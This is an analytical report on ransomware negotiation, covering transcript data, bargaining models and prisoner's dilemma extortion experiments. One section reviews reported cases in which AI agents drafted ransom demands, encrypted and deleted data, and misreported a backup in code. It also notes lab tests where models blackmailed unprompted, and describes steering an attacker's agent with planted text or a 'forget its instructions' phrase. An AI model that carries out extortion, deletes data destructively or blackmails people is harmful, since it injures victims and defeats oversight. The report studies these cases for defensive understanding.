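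According to the transcripts, LockBit's rigid approach brought in few payments, and larger amounts did not make up for it. Only three of its 45 victims paid, and the typical recorded payment was $40,000, compared with $150,000 for Akira and $280,000 for REvil. If the recorded payments are representative, Akira made about $84,000 per negotiation and LockBit less than $3,000. Meurs and colleagues suggest that LockBit's strategy was suboptimal.

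However, the figures may depend heavily on which chats became public. Meurs and colleagues describe their transcripts as chats that the gangs had published on their leak sites. A gang has reason to publish its talks with a firm that refused to pay, as a warning to others, and a firm that paid millions would want its chat kept private. If LockBit published more of its failures than Akira did, it would look less successful than it was. With only three payers, a few missing transcripts could change the figures considerably.

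Overall figures from the security company NordStellar look similar. eSecurity Planet's *Ransomware Negotiations Mirror Aggressive Sales Tactics* reports that 25.6% of the negotiations NordStellar analysed ended in payment, at a median discount of 57%. NordStellar may have used some of the same public chats, so its figures may not be independent confirmation.

### What happens in long talks

The transcripts also show a strong relationship between how much the two sides wrote and whether they reached a deal.

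| Messages exchanged | Transcripts | Gang gave a discount | Victim paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 43 | 0% | 0% |
| 11–25 | 44 | 22.7% | 4.5% |
| 26–50 | 65 | 46.2% | 20.0% |
| 51–100 | 63 | 73.0% | 44.4% |
| more than 100 | 22 | 86.4% | 45.5% |

How many messages a firm sends depends on whether it has decided to pay. A firm that has decided to pay has to write more, because it needs to test the key, agree on a price, ask where to send the money and confirm that it has arrived. A firm with good backups may read the demand and never write again. Message counts therefore don't show that a firm can get a better price just by sending more messages, or that a gang can get paid by keeping its victim talking.

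Across the 481 attacks, by contrast, Meurs and colleagues found that negotiations lasting more days went with more discounts but fewer payments. The two results are compatible if the sides exchange more messages when a deal is close and talks last longer when one side is stalling. Neither message count nor duration is a good measure of flexibility, since a gang can keep repeating the same demand.

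The transcripts also suggest that high opening demands may not help gangs get paid. Among talks with similar numbers of messages and similar discounts, victims were less likely to pay when the opening demand was higher.

Cerutti, Giacomin and colleagues, in *Preliminary Insights in the Language of Extortion in Ransomware Dialogues*, used the language model GPT-4o to label each message in a public collection of chats by what it does, such as ordering, promising or informing, and by the kind of argument it makes. People then checked the labels. Early messages are mostly instructions and statements about the attack. In the middle, the two sides assess each other's offers and appeal to fairness, for example when a victim pleads that it is a charity and the gang replies that it has discounts for small companies. Messages towards the end are mostly factual statements and confirmations, which fits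 the explanation that deals produce messages.

Four large gangs, Conti, REvil, Hive and Black Basta, used similar proportions of orders, information and bargaining, and Cerutti and colleagues conclude that the talks follow stable routines. A program could probably learn such a routine easily. But the study didn't test which arguments lower the price, so it can't show whether a program that sounded like Conti would bargain as well as Conti.

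There is little good evidence on how victims' negotiating tactics affect outcomes. Hack and Wu found that politer victims in their first dataset paid less, but this may be because firms with good alternatives to paying find it easier to stay polite. The thesis *Navigating the Shadows* tested strategies from traditional crisis negotiation and found no significant improvement in outcomes, but its sample was too small to rule out an improvement.

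### Deadlines that the gang doesn't enforce

Many gangs say that the price will double when a timer runs out. Meurs and colleagues write that experienced negotiators know this rarely happens. The second gang that Hack and Wu studied was willing to extend the timer in almost all of its negotiations while talks continued.

One firm faced a demand for $12 million and was still asking for time two days after the deadline. The gang told it to guarantee $1 million within 24 hours or the price would become $24 million. The firm said it couldn't. It then offered $1 million, $1.2 million, $1.35 million and $1.4 million, with each increase smaller than the last, as kidnap negotiators recommend. The gang settled for $1.5 million.

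Another gang demanded $13 million. When the firm offered $350,000, the gang replied, "We will never accept such ridiculous amount", and told the firm to make it ten times higher. The gang later said the price would double in 21 hours, with no discount after that. The firm got the price down to $500,000.

In both cases the gang used rigid language but behaved flexibly. A negotiator who had seen enough of these chats would treat the deadline as an opening position, and TechRadar's *'This is a sales tactic'* reports that NordStellar also found deadlines were often bluffs. But Hack and Wu chose their examples to illustrate good tactics, so firms that asked for more time and didn't get it are probably underrepresented.

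The timers were already automated. Hack and Wu include a screenshot of a notice telling a victim that the price has doubled because time has run out. Automation added little to the gang's credibility, because whoever was writing the messages could still agree to the old price. A stop button creates the same problem, but here victims could learn from earlier cases that gangs override their timers.

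Jigsaw, one of the gangs in the F-Secure test, automated the harm as well. Its software deleted some of the victim's files every hour and all of them after 72 hours. Seeing files disappear gave victims much better evidence that the threat was real than a countdown would. The makers of another program, Razy 5.0, claimed that it deleted files, but it didn't. Jigsaw's operators were still willing to lower the price by $25. A gang can therefore automate its threat and remain flexible about money, which may suit it better than being rigid about both.

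### How often gangs broke their promises

Gangs kept their promises more reliably than they stuck to their deadlines. In the study by Meurs and colleagues, 119 victims paid. Three of them (2.5%) never received a key, and another eight (6.7%) received one that came late, worked only in part or didn't work at first. At least nine (7.6%) faced a further demand.

Some of those demands were small. A manufacturer paid €6,000, was asked for another €4,500, and recovered its files after paying that too. Another firm paid €10,000, but the gang then said this was the price per server and demanded about €1.3 million. The firm refused and spent between €2.5 million and €3.5 million on recovery.

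These rates can serve as rough inputs to the earlier formula for the most a firm should pay. A firm with a 90% chance of losing $1,000,000 after refusing would pay up to $875,000 if it considered only the 2.5% risk of receiving no key. If it treated all 20 problems as total losses, its limit would still be about $732,000. The real risk could be higher, because Meurs and colleagues regard their figures on failed keys as a lower bound. The figures also provide little evidence about whether gangs deleted the stolen data.

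People sometimes persuaded a gang to keep its word. One victim negotiated a price of €22,000 but at first received only one of three decryption keys. The victim argued that failing to deliver would damage the gang's reputation, and the gang released the other two keys without further payment. A program might not have responded to that argument if it had already recorded the sale as complete, but the victim would not have needed to argue with a program that released all three keys on payment.

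### When refusing to haggle should be profitable

Economic models don't agree with the records on whether gangs should bargain. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues start with alternating offers and assume that the gang knows what the key is worth to the victim. Let *v* be that value. Suppose the gang values a payment next week at a fraction *g* of the same payment today, and the victim values getting its files back next week at a fraction *f* of getting them back today. Leaving out the gang's costs, its best opening demand is

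*p* = *v*(1 − *f*)/(1 − *gf*).

If a key is worth $100,000 to a firm that loses 10% of the value by waiting a week (*f* = 0.9), a gang that loses only 1% (*g* = 0.99) can demand about $92,000. A gang as impatient as the firm can demand about $53,000. Either gang could ask for nearly $100,000 if it could make a believable take-it-or-leave-it offer. Committing to a price is therefore worth about $47,000 to the impatient gang but only about $8,000 to the patient one, because its ability to wait already gets it most of the money.

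Hernandez-Castro and colleagues give a stronger reason for a gang to refuse discounts when it doesn't know what each victim would pay. If it lowers the price for one victim, later victims will hear of it and hold out for the same discount. They argue that a gang with a steady supply of new victims should build a reputation for never giving in. They predicted that Cerber's refusal to bargain would be the most profitable approach and that other gangs would adopt it.

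That prediction has not held up well. Akira, Conti and REvil all bargained. Of the four gangs with the most transcripts, LockBit came closest to Cerber's approach, and victims paid it least often. One possible explanation is that gangs attacking companies make expensive mistakes about how much each company can pay, and need a way to correct them.

Ryan and colleagues build this into their version of Selten's kidnapping game. The gang demands *R*, the firm offers *C*, and the gang walks away with probability

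1 − (*C*/*R*)^*a*,

where *a* measures its aggression. If the gang knew exactly what the files were worth, it should be infinitely aggressive and reject anything below its demand. When it can only estimate their value, the best level in their main example is 4.68. At that level, a firm that offers 90% of the demand has a 39% chance of losing its files, and one that offers 80% has a 65% chance.

For files worth 100, the gang then makes a profit of about 30. Doubling its aggression reduces the profit only slightly, to about 28. If it rejected every counteroffer, its profit would fall to about 17, because its demand would be too high about half the time. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the gang has to be willing to negotiate.

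But this conclusion depends on the gang demanding the full amount its estimate supports. If it instead demands about 22% less to allow for error and then refuses to negotiate, about 94% of firms in the same model would pay, and the gang's profit would rise to about 40. A cautious fixed price would then earn more than haggling, even for a gang that often misjudges its victims.

The difficulty is getting firms to believe that the price is fixed. The model assumes that they know how aggressive the gang is, but victims of real gangs have often seen them lower a price they had called final. A firm that mistook the lower price for an opening bid would make a counteroffer, and the gang would have to give in or lose the payment. A program that couldn't lower its price might solve this problem if victims could verify that it couldn't, but firms may still refuse a price they consider unfair.

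A more recent model gives the gang a weaker position because waiting reduces the value of the key. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware Negotiation*, assume that the key is worth only the losses it can still prevent, which shrink as the talks go on. Whoever makes an offer can claim the value that would disappear before the next one. Since the sides take turns making offers, each ends up with about half the key's value, provided that losses build up slowly and the gang would settle for very little. For a key worth $100,000, the gang gets about $50,000, compared with $92,000 for the patient gang in the earlier model.

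### A program that would agree the price for both sides

In the model by Zhang and colleagues, both sides do best to settle immediately if each knows the other's limit, but in practice neither wants to reveal its own. They therefore propose an automated mechanism in which the firm enters the most it would pay and the gang enters the least it would accept. Software calculates the outcome using garbled circuits, a cryptographic method that lets two computers produce a result together without sharing their inputs, so neither side has to trust a third party with its number.

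In one version of the rule, the software first offers the gang half of the firm's limit. If the limit is $800,000 and the gang would accept $200,000, the firm pays $400,000. If the gang's minimum is between $400,000 and $800,000, the software tosses a coin to decide whether the firm pays the full $800,000 or gets the key for nothing. If the gang's minimum is above the firm's limit, there is no deal. Zhang and colleagues also allow other settings, but whenever there is a deal, the firm pays half of its stated limit on average.

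They present a proof that both sides do best by entering their true limits. This holds for the firm if, as they assume, all limits within a range are equally likely. It doesn't seem to hold for the gang under the payoffs they define. A gang with a true minimum of $500,000 would receive $400,000 on average from this firm, which is less than the key is worth to it. It would have done better to enter a figure above $800,000 and get no deal. The gang doesn't know the firm's limit when it enters its own, but if limits are equally likely all the way down to zero, it does best on average by entering double its true minimum.

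The mechanism would then miss some of the deals it is meant to find. A gang willing to accept $200,000 would enter $400,000, and a firm able to pay $300,000 would get no key. Such exaggeration also slows ordinary bargaining, but here nobody could correct it with a second offer.

The parties would also have to comply with the software's result. Zhang and colleagues rely on the gang's concern for its reputation to make it release the key. They also discuss Vakilinia and colleagues' earlier proposal to exchange the money and the key simultaneously through a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain). Without such a mechanism, a gang that lost the coin toss would still hold a key worth up to $800,000 to the firm and would be expected to give it away.

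## Reported cases of extortion run by AI systems

People ran the negotiations in those transcripts. Since mid-2025, security companies and the AI developer Anthropic have also described extortion in which language models did part of the criminals' work, though which part varied considerably between cases. In these cases a criminal wanted the extortion from the start, whereas in laboratory tests models have sometimes resorted to blackmail unprompted.

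| Case | Software's part | People's part | Demand | Could the criminal keep the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL GROUP, 2025 | opened talks, sent threats, raised demands | watched the chats, set deadlines, could take over | about $1 million in one chat | yes for the files, but nobody could check that stolen data was gone |
| Extortion using Claude, 2025 | analysed stolen data, suggested sums, wrote the notes | gave instructions | $75,000 to $500,000 | nobody could check |
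| FulcrumSec, 2025–26 | analysed stolen data, wrote reports for the press | stole the data and apparently ran the talks | $25 million from one company | nobody could check |
| JADEPUFFER, first attack, 2026 | locked and deleted data, wrote the note | set up the agent | no sum in the note | no |
| JADEPUFFER, second attack, 2026 | carried out the attack | set up the agent | no sum in the note | yes, if somebody held the right key |

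### Deciding how much to ask for

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal copied the victims' data and threatened to publish it, but did not encrypt their files. Claude used the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes asking for $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. The notes set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties that grew over time.

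A gang usually has to guess what a victim can pay. In the model by Ryan and colleagues, the gang should accept some offers below its demand because of this uncertainty, but should accept none if it knows the exact value of the files. Software that reads a victim's accounts quickly and accurately would therefore make an inflexible demand more profitable, even if a person handled the whole negotiation. A firm would also find it harder to claim that it couldn't pay. But Anthropic doesn't report how accurate Claude's estimates were or whether the criminal lowered the demand. Anthropic's sample note calls the demand non-negotiable, but the company labels the sample as simulated, and real gangs often say the same and then bargain.

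Claude also wrote "profit plans" that listed several ways to make money from each victim. The criminal could blackmail the organisation, sell its data to other criminals, or blackmail individuals whose details were in the files. In the simulated example, the recommended plan is to blackmail the organisation first and keep the data sale as a fallback.

As with any stolen data, a possible buyer makes the threat to sell more believable and the promise not to sell after payment less believable. A charity that paid to protect its donor list might find that the criminal still approached the donors individually.

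FulcrumSec, an established gang that steals data, has since used AI for similar work, including explaining its ransom amounts to victims (Uren, 2026, *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations*). In June 2026 the group told the website DataBreaches that it had taken 700,717 files from the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. It said that a team of AI agents had studied the company's private models, and that the stolen material could save a competitor three to five years of work. Its opening demand was $25 million.

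This kind of analysis mainly affects how much the target expects to lose from a leak. It gives the target little new reason to think that the leak will happen or that payment will prevent it. The figure of three to five years came from the group demanding payment, and what the data would save a competitor may differ from what its release would cost Novo Nordisk.

FulcrumSec also sends journalists and researchers polished, AI-written reports on its thefts. After an attack on the technology company Avnet, it gave one security account on X a list of the stolen files, images of some of them, and an explanation of its logo. Such publicity can pressure a victim, but it also lets later victims compare the group's opening demand with what it finally accepts.

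### The chatbot on the negotiation page

Arda Büyükkaya described Global Group's chatbot in *GLOBAL GROUP* (2025), six days before Picus Security did. According to Büyükkaya, the gang promoted AI negotiation in a video for potential affiliates and offered them 85% of each ransom. Affiliates who didn't speak English could use the chatbot to negotiate with victims.

It is less clear whether the chatbot ever set a price itself. Axios attributes demands of $1 million or more to the chatbot, based on transcripts that Picus reviewed. Büyükkaya reproduces a negotiation page demanding $1 million (about 9.5 bitcoin at the time) within 48 hours, but says an affiliate made the demand. Infosecurity Magazine quotes a demand from the Picus transcripts that is also for 9.5 bitcoin, so Picus and Büyükkaya may have seen the same conversation. If so, a person may have chosen the figure in the best-known example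 of a chatbot demanding a million dollars.

The chatbot could also raise its demands and send stronger threats over time. Neither Axios nor Infosecurity Magazine explains whether it followed a fixed schedule or chose its own moments. If the schedule was fixed, a negotiator who had seen it once would know what to expect the next time. An affiliate could still step in and restore the old price, so the increases were no more binding than the timers that human-run gangs often ignored.

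Picus expected the chatbot to let Global Group talk to victims in many time zones and languages without an operator present. That could make small ransoms worth negotiating, but the only published price suggests that the gang wanted large ones.

The gang didn't last long enough to show whether its chatbot worked. Intrinsec's *Global Group* (2025) counts more than 30 victims that the gang claimed from June 2025 and none after 20 August, and the gang's leak site has since gone offline. By comparison, all ransomware groups together claimed 1,591 victims in the second quarter of 2025, according to GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026). Intrinsec also found that the gang had made serious security mistakes and showed few signs of having affiliates, so it may have failed for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

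### A ransom demand with no key

The security company Sysdig uses the name JADEPUFFER for the operator of what it considers the first extortion attack run entirely by a language model. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reports that the agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records on a database server, deleted the originals, and left a note with a Bitcoin address and an email address. The agent had generated a random key, displayed it once, and never saved or sent it, so nobody could have restored the records even if the victim had paid.

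The agent then deleted whole databases. According to a comment in its code, they were already backed up to another server, but Clark found no evidence of a backup.

In terms of the earlier formula, the loss was certain whether a victim refused to pay (*r* = 1) or paid (*c* = 1), so it made no sense to pay anything. But a victim had no obvious way of knowing this. In the police and response-company records that Meurs and colleagues studied, only 2.5% of payers never received a key. A firm that relied on that figure would have been willing to pay up to $975,000 to avoid a loss of $1,000,000 that paying could not prevent.

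A threatener who automates the harm has to make sure that it can still be undone. Once the key was lost, a victim who refused was certain to suffer the harm, just as if the operator had been perfectly committed to the threat. But a victim who complied would suffer it too, because the operator could no longer undo it. The demand could therefore work only by deceiving the victim. There is no sign that the operator intended this.

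A victim could have protected itself by asking for a test decryption, which an operator without the key couldn't have provided. Published code can make a threat more believable, but in this case Sysdig's researchers read the agent's code and found that the promise of decryption was worthless.

Attacks like this could also cost other gangs money. Suppose one attack in five destroyed the key and victims couldn't tell which. The chance that a paying victim got nothing would rise from 2.5% to 22%, and the most a firm would pay to avoid the $1,000,000 loss would fall from $975,000 to $780,000. Gangs that kept their keys would have more reason to offer test decryptions.

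The operator returned later in July 2026. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, reports that the new software locked each encryption key with a second key, so that whoever held the matching private key could restore the files. The operator could now keep its promise to restore them. ZeroFox, another security company, interprets the change as deliberate learning by the operator between attacks.

The new note gave victims seven days to make contact, after which the operator would permanently delete the key. Victims couldn't check whether a program would delete the key automatically or a person would decide. The note still didn't name a price. Clark found no leak site and no sign of data theft, so the locked files were the operator's only leverage.

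Those files included trained AI models, which Sysdig estimates would cost $75,000 to $500,000 each to rebuild. A firm with a good backup would have little reason to pay, while one without a backup would have some reason to pay up to about the cost of rebuilding. But it would have to trust the operator to restore its files, and the operator's first victim could not have got its data back.

### Payments, and who reports them

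Nobody has published evidence of a payment to Global Group, to the criminal who used Claude, or to JADEPUFFER. There are a few hints, but none is strong.

Intrinsec found a forum post from June 2025 in which Global Group's seller accused a former programmer of stealing payments. The accusation suggests that somebody had paid, but the seller had also run earlier ransomware brands, so the money may have come from victims of those brands. Intrinsec also infers that the business may have been profitable because the seller could spend about $3,000 to settle a dispute, but that is a very small sum for ransomware.

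The Bitcoin address in JADEPUFFER's first note has received about 46 bitcoin in 737 transactions, but it is also a standard example address in Bitcoin's documentation. Clark can't tell whether the operator controlled the address or the language model reproduced it from its training data. If the model reproduced it, a victim who paid would have sent the money to a stranger.

Parts of the JADEPUFFER story may not have involved a real victim. Clark mentions text "planted" for the agent to read and a file saved "inside the jail", which suggests that the machine where the first attack began, and where the second took place, was a decoy for studying attackers. An attack on a decoy can show what an agent will do, but not whether a real company would pay.

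Uren describes one person who used AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies and another who used it to break into at least 14 companies. Both struggled to make money from it. Uren contrasts them with established gangs such as FulcrumSec and DragonForce, which have a record of negotiating with victims and sometimes getting paid. GuidePoint Security believes DragonForce uses language models to write convincing threats. DragonForce has also told victims that it has lawyers on staff, to suggest that it understands the legal trouble they face. The difference suggests that getting paid depends on skills and a reputation that an AI agent doesn't automatically provide. The established gangs might also have collected the same ransoms without AI.

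More recent reports also describe people and agents dividing the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a data theft in which suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for demanding money to keep stolen data private, used agents to do nearly all the work. Anthropic found that in the operations it studied, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken.

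Two reports from November 2026 are relevant mainly because they show which decisions people made themselves. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) says that the people behind the Aur0ra ransomware decided when to deploy it. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, 2026) describes an attack on British schools using 3AM ransomware, in which a person seems to have chosen each step while a model retried the ones that failed. Neither case provides evidence that software set or negotiated a ransom.

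Most of these accounts come from companies that sell protection against such attacks, and reporting an unprecedented AI attack is good publicity for them. Their incentives differ, though. GuidePoint Security, which negotiates for victims, concluded from data on the second quarter of 2026 that criminals mostly use AI to do familiar tasks more cheaply. Anthropic can see what criminals asked its own model to do, but it knows less about what happened after a victim read the extortion note.

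The Global Group evidence also depends heavily on the gang's own marketing. Check Point's *Ransomware in Q2 2025* (2025) says that the gang "advertises" AI negotiation support, which is weaker evidence than a record of affiliates relying on it. The transcripts Picus reviewed do show that the negotiation page was used.

### What negotiators say about bots

Few negotiators have described dealing with a bot firsthand. In 2025 James Turgal of the security company Optiv told IT Brew that a few gangs were using automated negotiation, and that it let them talk to many victims around the clock and in other languages. Grayson North of GuidePoint Security had seen messages that read like a language model's work but had not encountered a negotiating chatbot. A person can easily paste in text from a language model, so the style of a message doesn't show whether a person or a model is making the decisions.

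North's team sometimes appeals to a criminal's sympathy, for example by explaining that two brothers founded the company and don't have a million dollars. IT Brew's reporter doubted that this would work on a chatbot. But the gang also learns from the appeal that its demand may exceed what the firm can raise. A chatbot that ignored this would be more rigid than a person who lowered the ransom. A chatbot that could check the claim against the firm's stolen financial records might respond more accurately than a person, but in none of the cases here did a chatbot both negotiate and make such a check.

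North would ask a chatbot for a list of stolen files or proof that the gang had a particular one, and would probably ask to speak to a human. Asking for a human makes sense if the chatbot has no authority to lower the price. Global Group's affiliates could take over a conversation from their phones, and Notebookcheck reports at second hand that people step in when talks escalate or become complicated. There is no evidence in these accounts that gangs routinely have people handle negotiations with their largest victims, although an affiliate would have an obvious reason to watch a million-dollar negotiation.

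Negotiators have also warned ransomware victims against letting a chatbot reply to attackers for them. In *Don't Respond to Ransomware Attackers With AI, Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025), Moty Cristal of the incident response company Sygnia argues that AI misses emotional cues and could make a tense exchange worse. Gangs sometimes keep access to a victim's systems and may encrypt more files or wipe them if they feel insulted or strung along.

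Cristal worries in particular that a chatbot might advise the victim to tell the gang it won't pay. Once the gang has the files, refusing outright mostly gives it a reason to stop talking and publish them. Continuing to talk gains time and may reveal what the gang took, how it got in, and whether it would accept less.

The advice dates from March 2025, and Sygnia sells the services of human negotiators. Cristal and Jackson do not compare settlements reached by people with those reached by software, so their warning is best read as a description of mistakes to avoid. A firm could configure its software never to refuse outright and have a person approve every message. That would address much of the concern but lose some of the speed that made automation attractive.

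### Can a victim manipulate the gang's chatbot?

None of these reports describes a victim who manipulated an attacker's chatbot into lowering a ransom or releasing a key. North joked about telling one to forget its instructions and hand over the decryption key for a penny, but didn't recommend trying it. Victims who succeeded might keep it secret, since they would have little reason to tell the gang about the weakness.

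A victim's potential gain would depend on what the chatbot controlled and what information it had. If it only wrote messages, the affiliate could cancel the chatbot's agreement to accept a penny. If it had access to the lowest price the affiliate would take, the victim might get it to reveal that figure, which would help greatly in the bargaining. A gang, like a firm, can avoid this risk by withholding the limit from its software.

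The closest evidence comes from the attack on Sysdig's apparent decoy. Clark reports that the JADEPUFFER agent read text placed where it would find it and took an action that made sense only if it had understood the text, and that it did this again in sessions weeks apart. Clark doesn't say what the action was, and no ransom was being discussed, but the target's side influenced what an attacker's agent did just by leaving text for it to read.

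## Laboratory experiments with people facing an extortionate program

Unlike the reported cases of AI-run extortion, laboratory experiments can compare how people respond to a program and to a person. The most direct experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice.

| Program | Person | Program's points | Person's points |
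|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| defects | defects | 1 | 1 |

In a single round, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. Over many rounds, each can reward or punish the other's earlier choices, which can make cooperation worthwhile. Until 2012, game theorists generally assumed that no simple rule could use these rewards and punishments to enforce an unfair share.

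### A fixed rule that takes three times as much

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that such rules exist and called them extortionate. The most important one for the experiments depends only on the previous round. It cooperates with probability 9/13 if both players cooperated, and with probability 7/13 if it defected while the person cooperated. Otherwise it defects, including in the first round.

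Suppose the person always cooperates, and let *x* be the share of rounds in which the program does. In the long run,

*x* = (9/13)*x* + (7/13)(1 − *x*),

which gives *x* = 7/11. The program earns 3 points in 7/11 of the rounds and 5 in the rest, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. The person earns 3 in 7/11 of the rounds and nothing in the rest, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. Each would have got 1 if neither had ever cooperated. Above that level, the program gains 30/11 and the person gains 10/11, so the program gains exactly three times as much.

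The ratio is the same however the person plays. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) give a short, simple proof for this rule in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. In the proof, the program's chance of cooperating is 1 in a round where it cooperated and 0 in a round where it defected. The table shows how that chance changes in the following round, alongside a measure of how the points were shared.

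| Previous round | Change in the program's chance of cooperating | Program's gain above 1, minus three times the person's |
|---|---|---|
| both cooperated | −4/13 | −4 |
| only the program cooperated | −13/13 | −13 |
| only the person cooperated | +7/13 | +7 |
| both defected | 0 | 0 |

The last column is always 13 times the middle one. A probability can't keep rising or falling forever, so over a long game the changes in the middle column average out to zero. The last column therefore also averages zero, so the program's gain is three times the person's. In a game of only 60 rounds, the expected discrepancy is at most 0.15 points per round.

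A person can therefore earn an extra point only if the program earns three more. Someone who tries only to improve their own score will tend to cooperate more and more. Press and Dyson simulated a learner of this kind against a greedier rule that earns five extra points for each one the learner gains. In every run the learner ended up cooperating fully, with 1.59 points a round against the program's 3.94. A learning program could drift toward cooperation in the same way. Press and Dyson also prove that remembering the whole game gives a player no advantage over an opponent who remembers one round.

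Raising the multiple is useful to the program only up to a point. As the multiple rises, the most the program can earn approaches 4.33, while the most the person can earn falls towards 1, and at 1 the person gains nothing by cooperating.

Being predictable doesn't make this rule easier to exploit, as it usually would for an agent. A person who knows the rule perfectly can earn at most 1.91, and earning that much gives the program its highest possible score. The rule does badly against a copy of itself, however. Both copies defect in the first round and in every round after it, like two negotiators who have each committed to taking nine slices out of ten.

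### How this differs from an announced threat

A firm that refuses to pay a ransom knows that somebody has demanded one, because the ransom note states a price, a harm and usually a deadline. The extortionate program states nothing, so the person has to work out from its moves that cooperating more would raise their payoff. This is difficult because the moves are partly random. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out that the definition of such a rule requires a precise algebraic relationship between its probabilities, which nobody could infer from a few rounds. A person who keeps defecting may therefore be refusing to be extorted or may not have understood the game.

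Commitment also serves a different purpose here, which is to make the reward for cooperating credible. Carrying out a strict threat leaves the threatener worse off, but in this game defecting always earns the program more in the current round, so the person has no reason to doubt that it will defect. The person does have reason to doubt the reward, because once they cooperate in every round, the program's owner could replace the rule with one that always defects and collect 5 a round instead of 3.73. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund note that successful extortioners face this temptation, and that extortion lasts only if they stick to their strategy. A fixed program never adapts, and in their simulation of two populations that adapt to each other, the side that adapts more slowly learns to extort the other. In one example, that side takes more than 90% of the gains.

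Whether the rule makes the person worse off depends on the baseline, as it does for threats and offers in general. By giving in, the person earns more than if neither player ever cooperated, but over a point a round less than if both always did. Press and Dyson liken the game to an ultimatum, in which the person can turn down a poor share, leaving both sides worse off, and hope for better terms. That hope makes sense only if the other side might change its rule. If it has fixed the rule and "gone to lunch", as they put it, resistance is futile. People who know they are playing against a fixed program are in that position, so the experiments can test whether they stop resisting.

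### Sixty rounds against an unidentified opponent

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) ran the first test, reported in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*. They had 60 first-year biology students in Germany each play 60 rounds against one of four programs. The students did not know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program. Each point was worth 10 cents.

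Two of the programs were extortionate. The strong version was the rule above, and the mild version took one and a half times the person's gain instead of three times. The other two were generous. The strong generous program cooperates in the first round and after any round in which the person cooperated. After a round in which the person defected, it cooperates with probability 2/11 if it had cooperated itself and 4/11 if it had not. In the long run it never earns more than the person, and if the person earns less than 3 points a round, the program's shortfall from 3 is three times as large.

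The two strong programs offer people nearly the same financial incentive to cooperate. Against the extortionate one, always cooperating earns 1.91 and always defecting earns 1, a difference of 0.91. Against the generous one, the figures are 3 and 2.23, a difference of 0.77. If people cared only about money, they should have cooperated about equally with both, or slightly more with the extortionate one.

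Participants cooperated in 34% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 68% against the generous ones. The extortionate programs beat their opponents, as the mathematics guarantees, but earned less than the generous programs. The strong extortionate program averaged 1.92 points a round and the strong generous one 2.37. The mild extortionate program averaged 2.08 and the mild generous one 2.35.

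The students facing the strong extortioner earned an average of €7.65 from the game. They could have expected about €11.20 by always cooperating, so resisting cost them roughly €3.60 each. It also reduced the program's winnings, which it could not keep, by about €11. Hilbe and colleagues describe this as costly punishment, at a price close to what people pay in experiments where they can fine each other directly.

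The gap widened as the game went on. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data for the two strong programs. In the first three rounds, people cooperated about 31% of the time. In the last three, they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous program but only 33% with the extortioner. A third of the students facing either extortionate program never cooperated in the last ten rounds, compared with one of the 30 facing a generous program.

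A dislike of unfairness would explain this pattern. More than half of the students said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. In simulations by McAvoy and colleagues, a learner whose objective was only its own earnings learned to cooperate with both programs, while one whose objective also included fairness, like the students, failed to cooperate fully with the extortioner.

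A simpler explanation could account for part of the gap. The students cooperated 81% of the time when their opponent had just cooperated and 22% of the time when it had just defected. Anyone who responds this way will cooperate less with a program that defects more, even if they have no view about fairness.

Extortion is also harder to learn about. After both sides have defected, the extortionate program never cooperates first. A person who tries cooperating gets nothing in that round, and the program has a 6 in 13 chance of defecting again in the next. The generous program cooperates after 36% of mutual defections without the person having to cooperate first. The programs were equally complex, as Hilbe and colleagues argue, but a generous program gives people more opportunities to discover that cooperation earns them more.

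### Telling people that they face a program

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, used the two strong programs again with 256 students at Zhejiang University in China. They told half of the students that their opponent would be a fixed computer program and the other half only that it would be "a fixed opponent". Some students played about 60 rounds and others about 500, so with two programs there were eight groups of 32.

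| What people knew | Rounds | Which program earned more | Cooperation with the extortioner over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed opponent | 60 | generous | no clear trend |
| fixed opponent | 500 | generous | fell |
| computer program | 60 | no clear difference | no clear trend |
| computer program | 500 | extortionate | rose |

The extortionate program outscored the generous one only when people both knew about the program and played 500 rounds. Under those conditions, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26, although people cooperated with them at nearly the same rate (68% and 65%). Half of the extortionate programs averaged more than 3 points, which is what two players who always cooperate would each get. In the last 60 rounds, the whole group averaged 3.13.

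People earned much less against the extortionate program than against the generous one. By the three-to-one relation, an extortioner's average of 2.94 means that its opponents earned about 1.65, compared with about 2.75 for people facing the generous program. Giving in to extortion was still their best option, because holding out would have left them with even less.

In the short game, knowing that they faced a program removed the generous program's lead in earnings, but people still cooperated more with it than with the extortioner. McAvoy and colleagues write that the difference in cooperation disappears when people know they face a computer, but this holds only for the 500-round game. People who played 500 rounds without knowing what they were facing cooperated less with the extortioner as the game went on, even though they had time to discover that cooperating would earn them more.

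Wang and colleagues suggest that people need many rounds to learn how a partly random opponent behaves. But students in the long games already behaved differently from those in the short games during the first 60 rounds, when both groups had had the same opportunity to learn. The students seem to have known roughly how long their game would be, so some in the long games may have cooperated early because they expected to benefit for longer.

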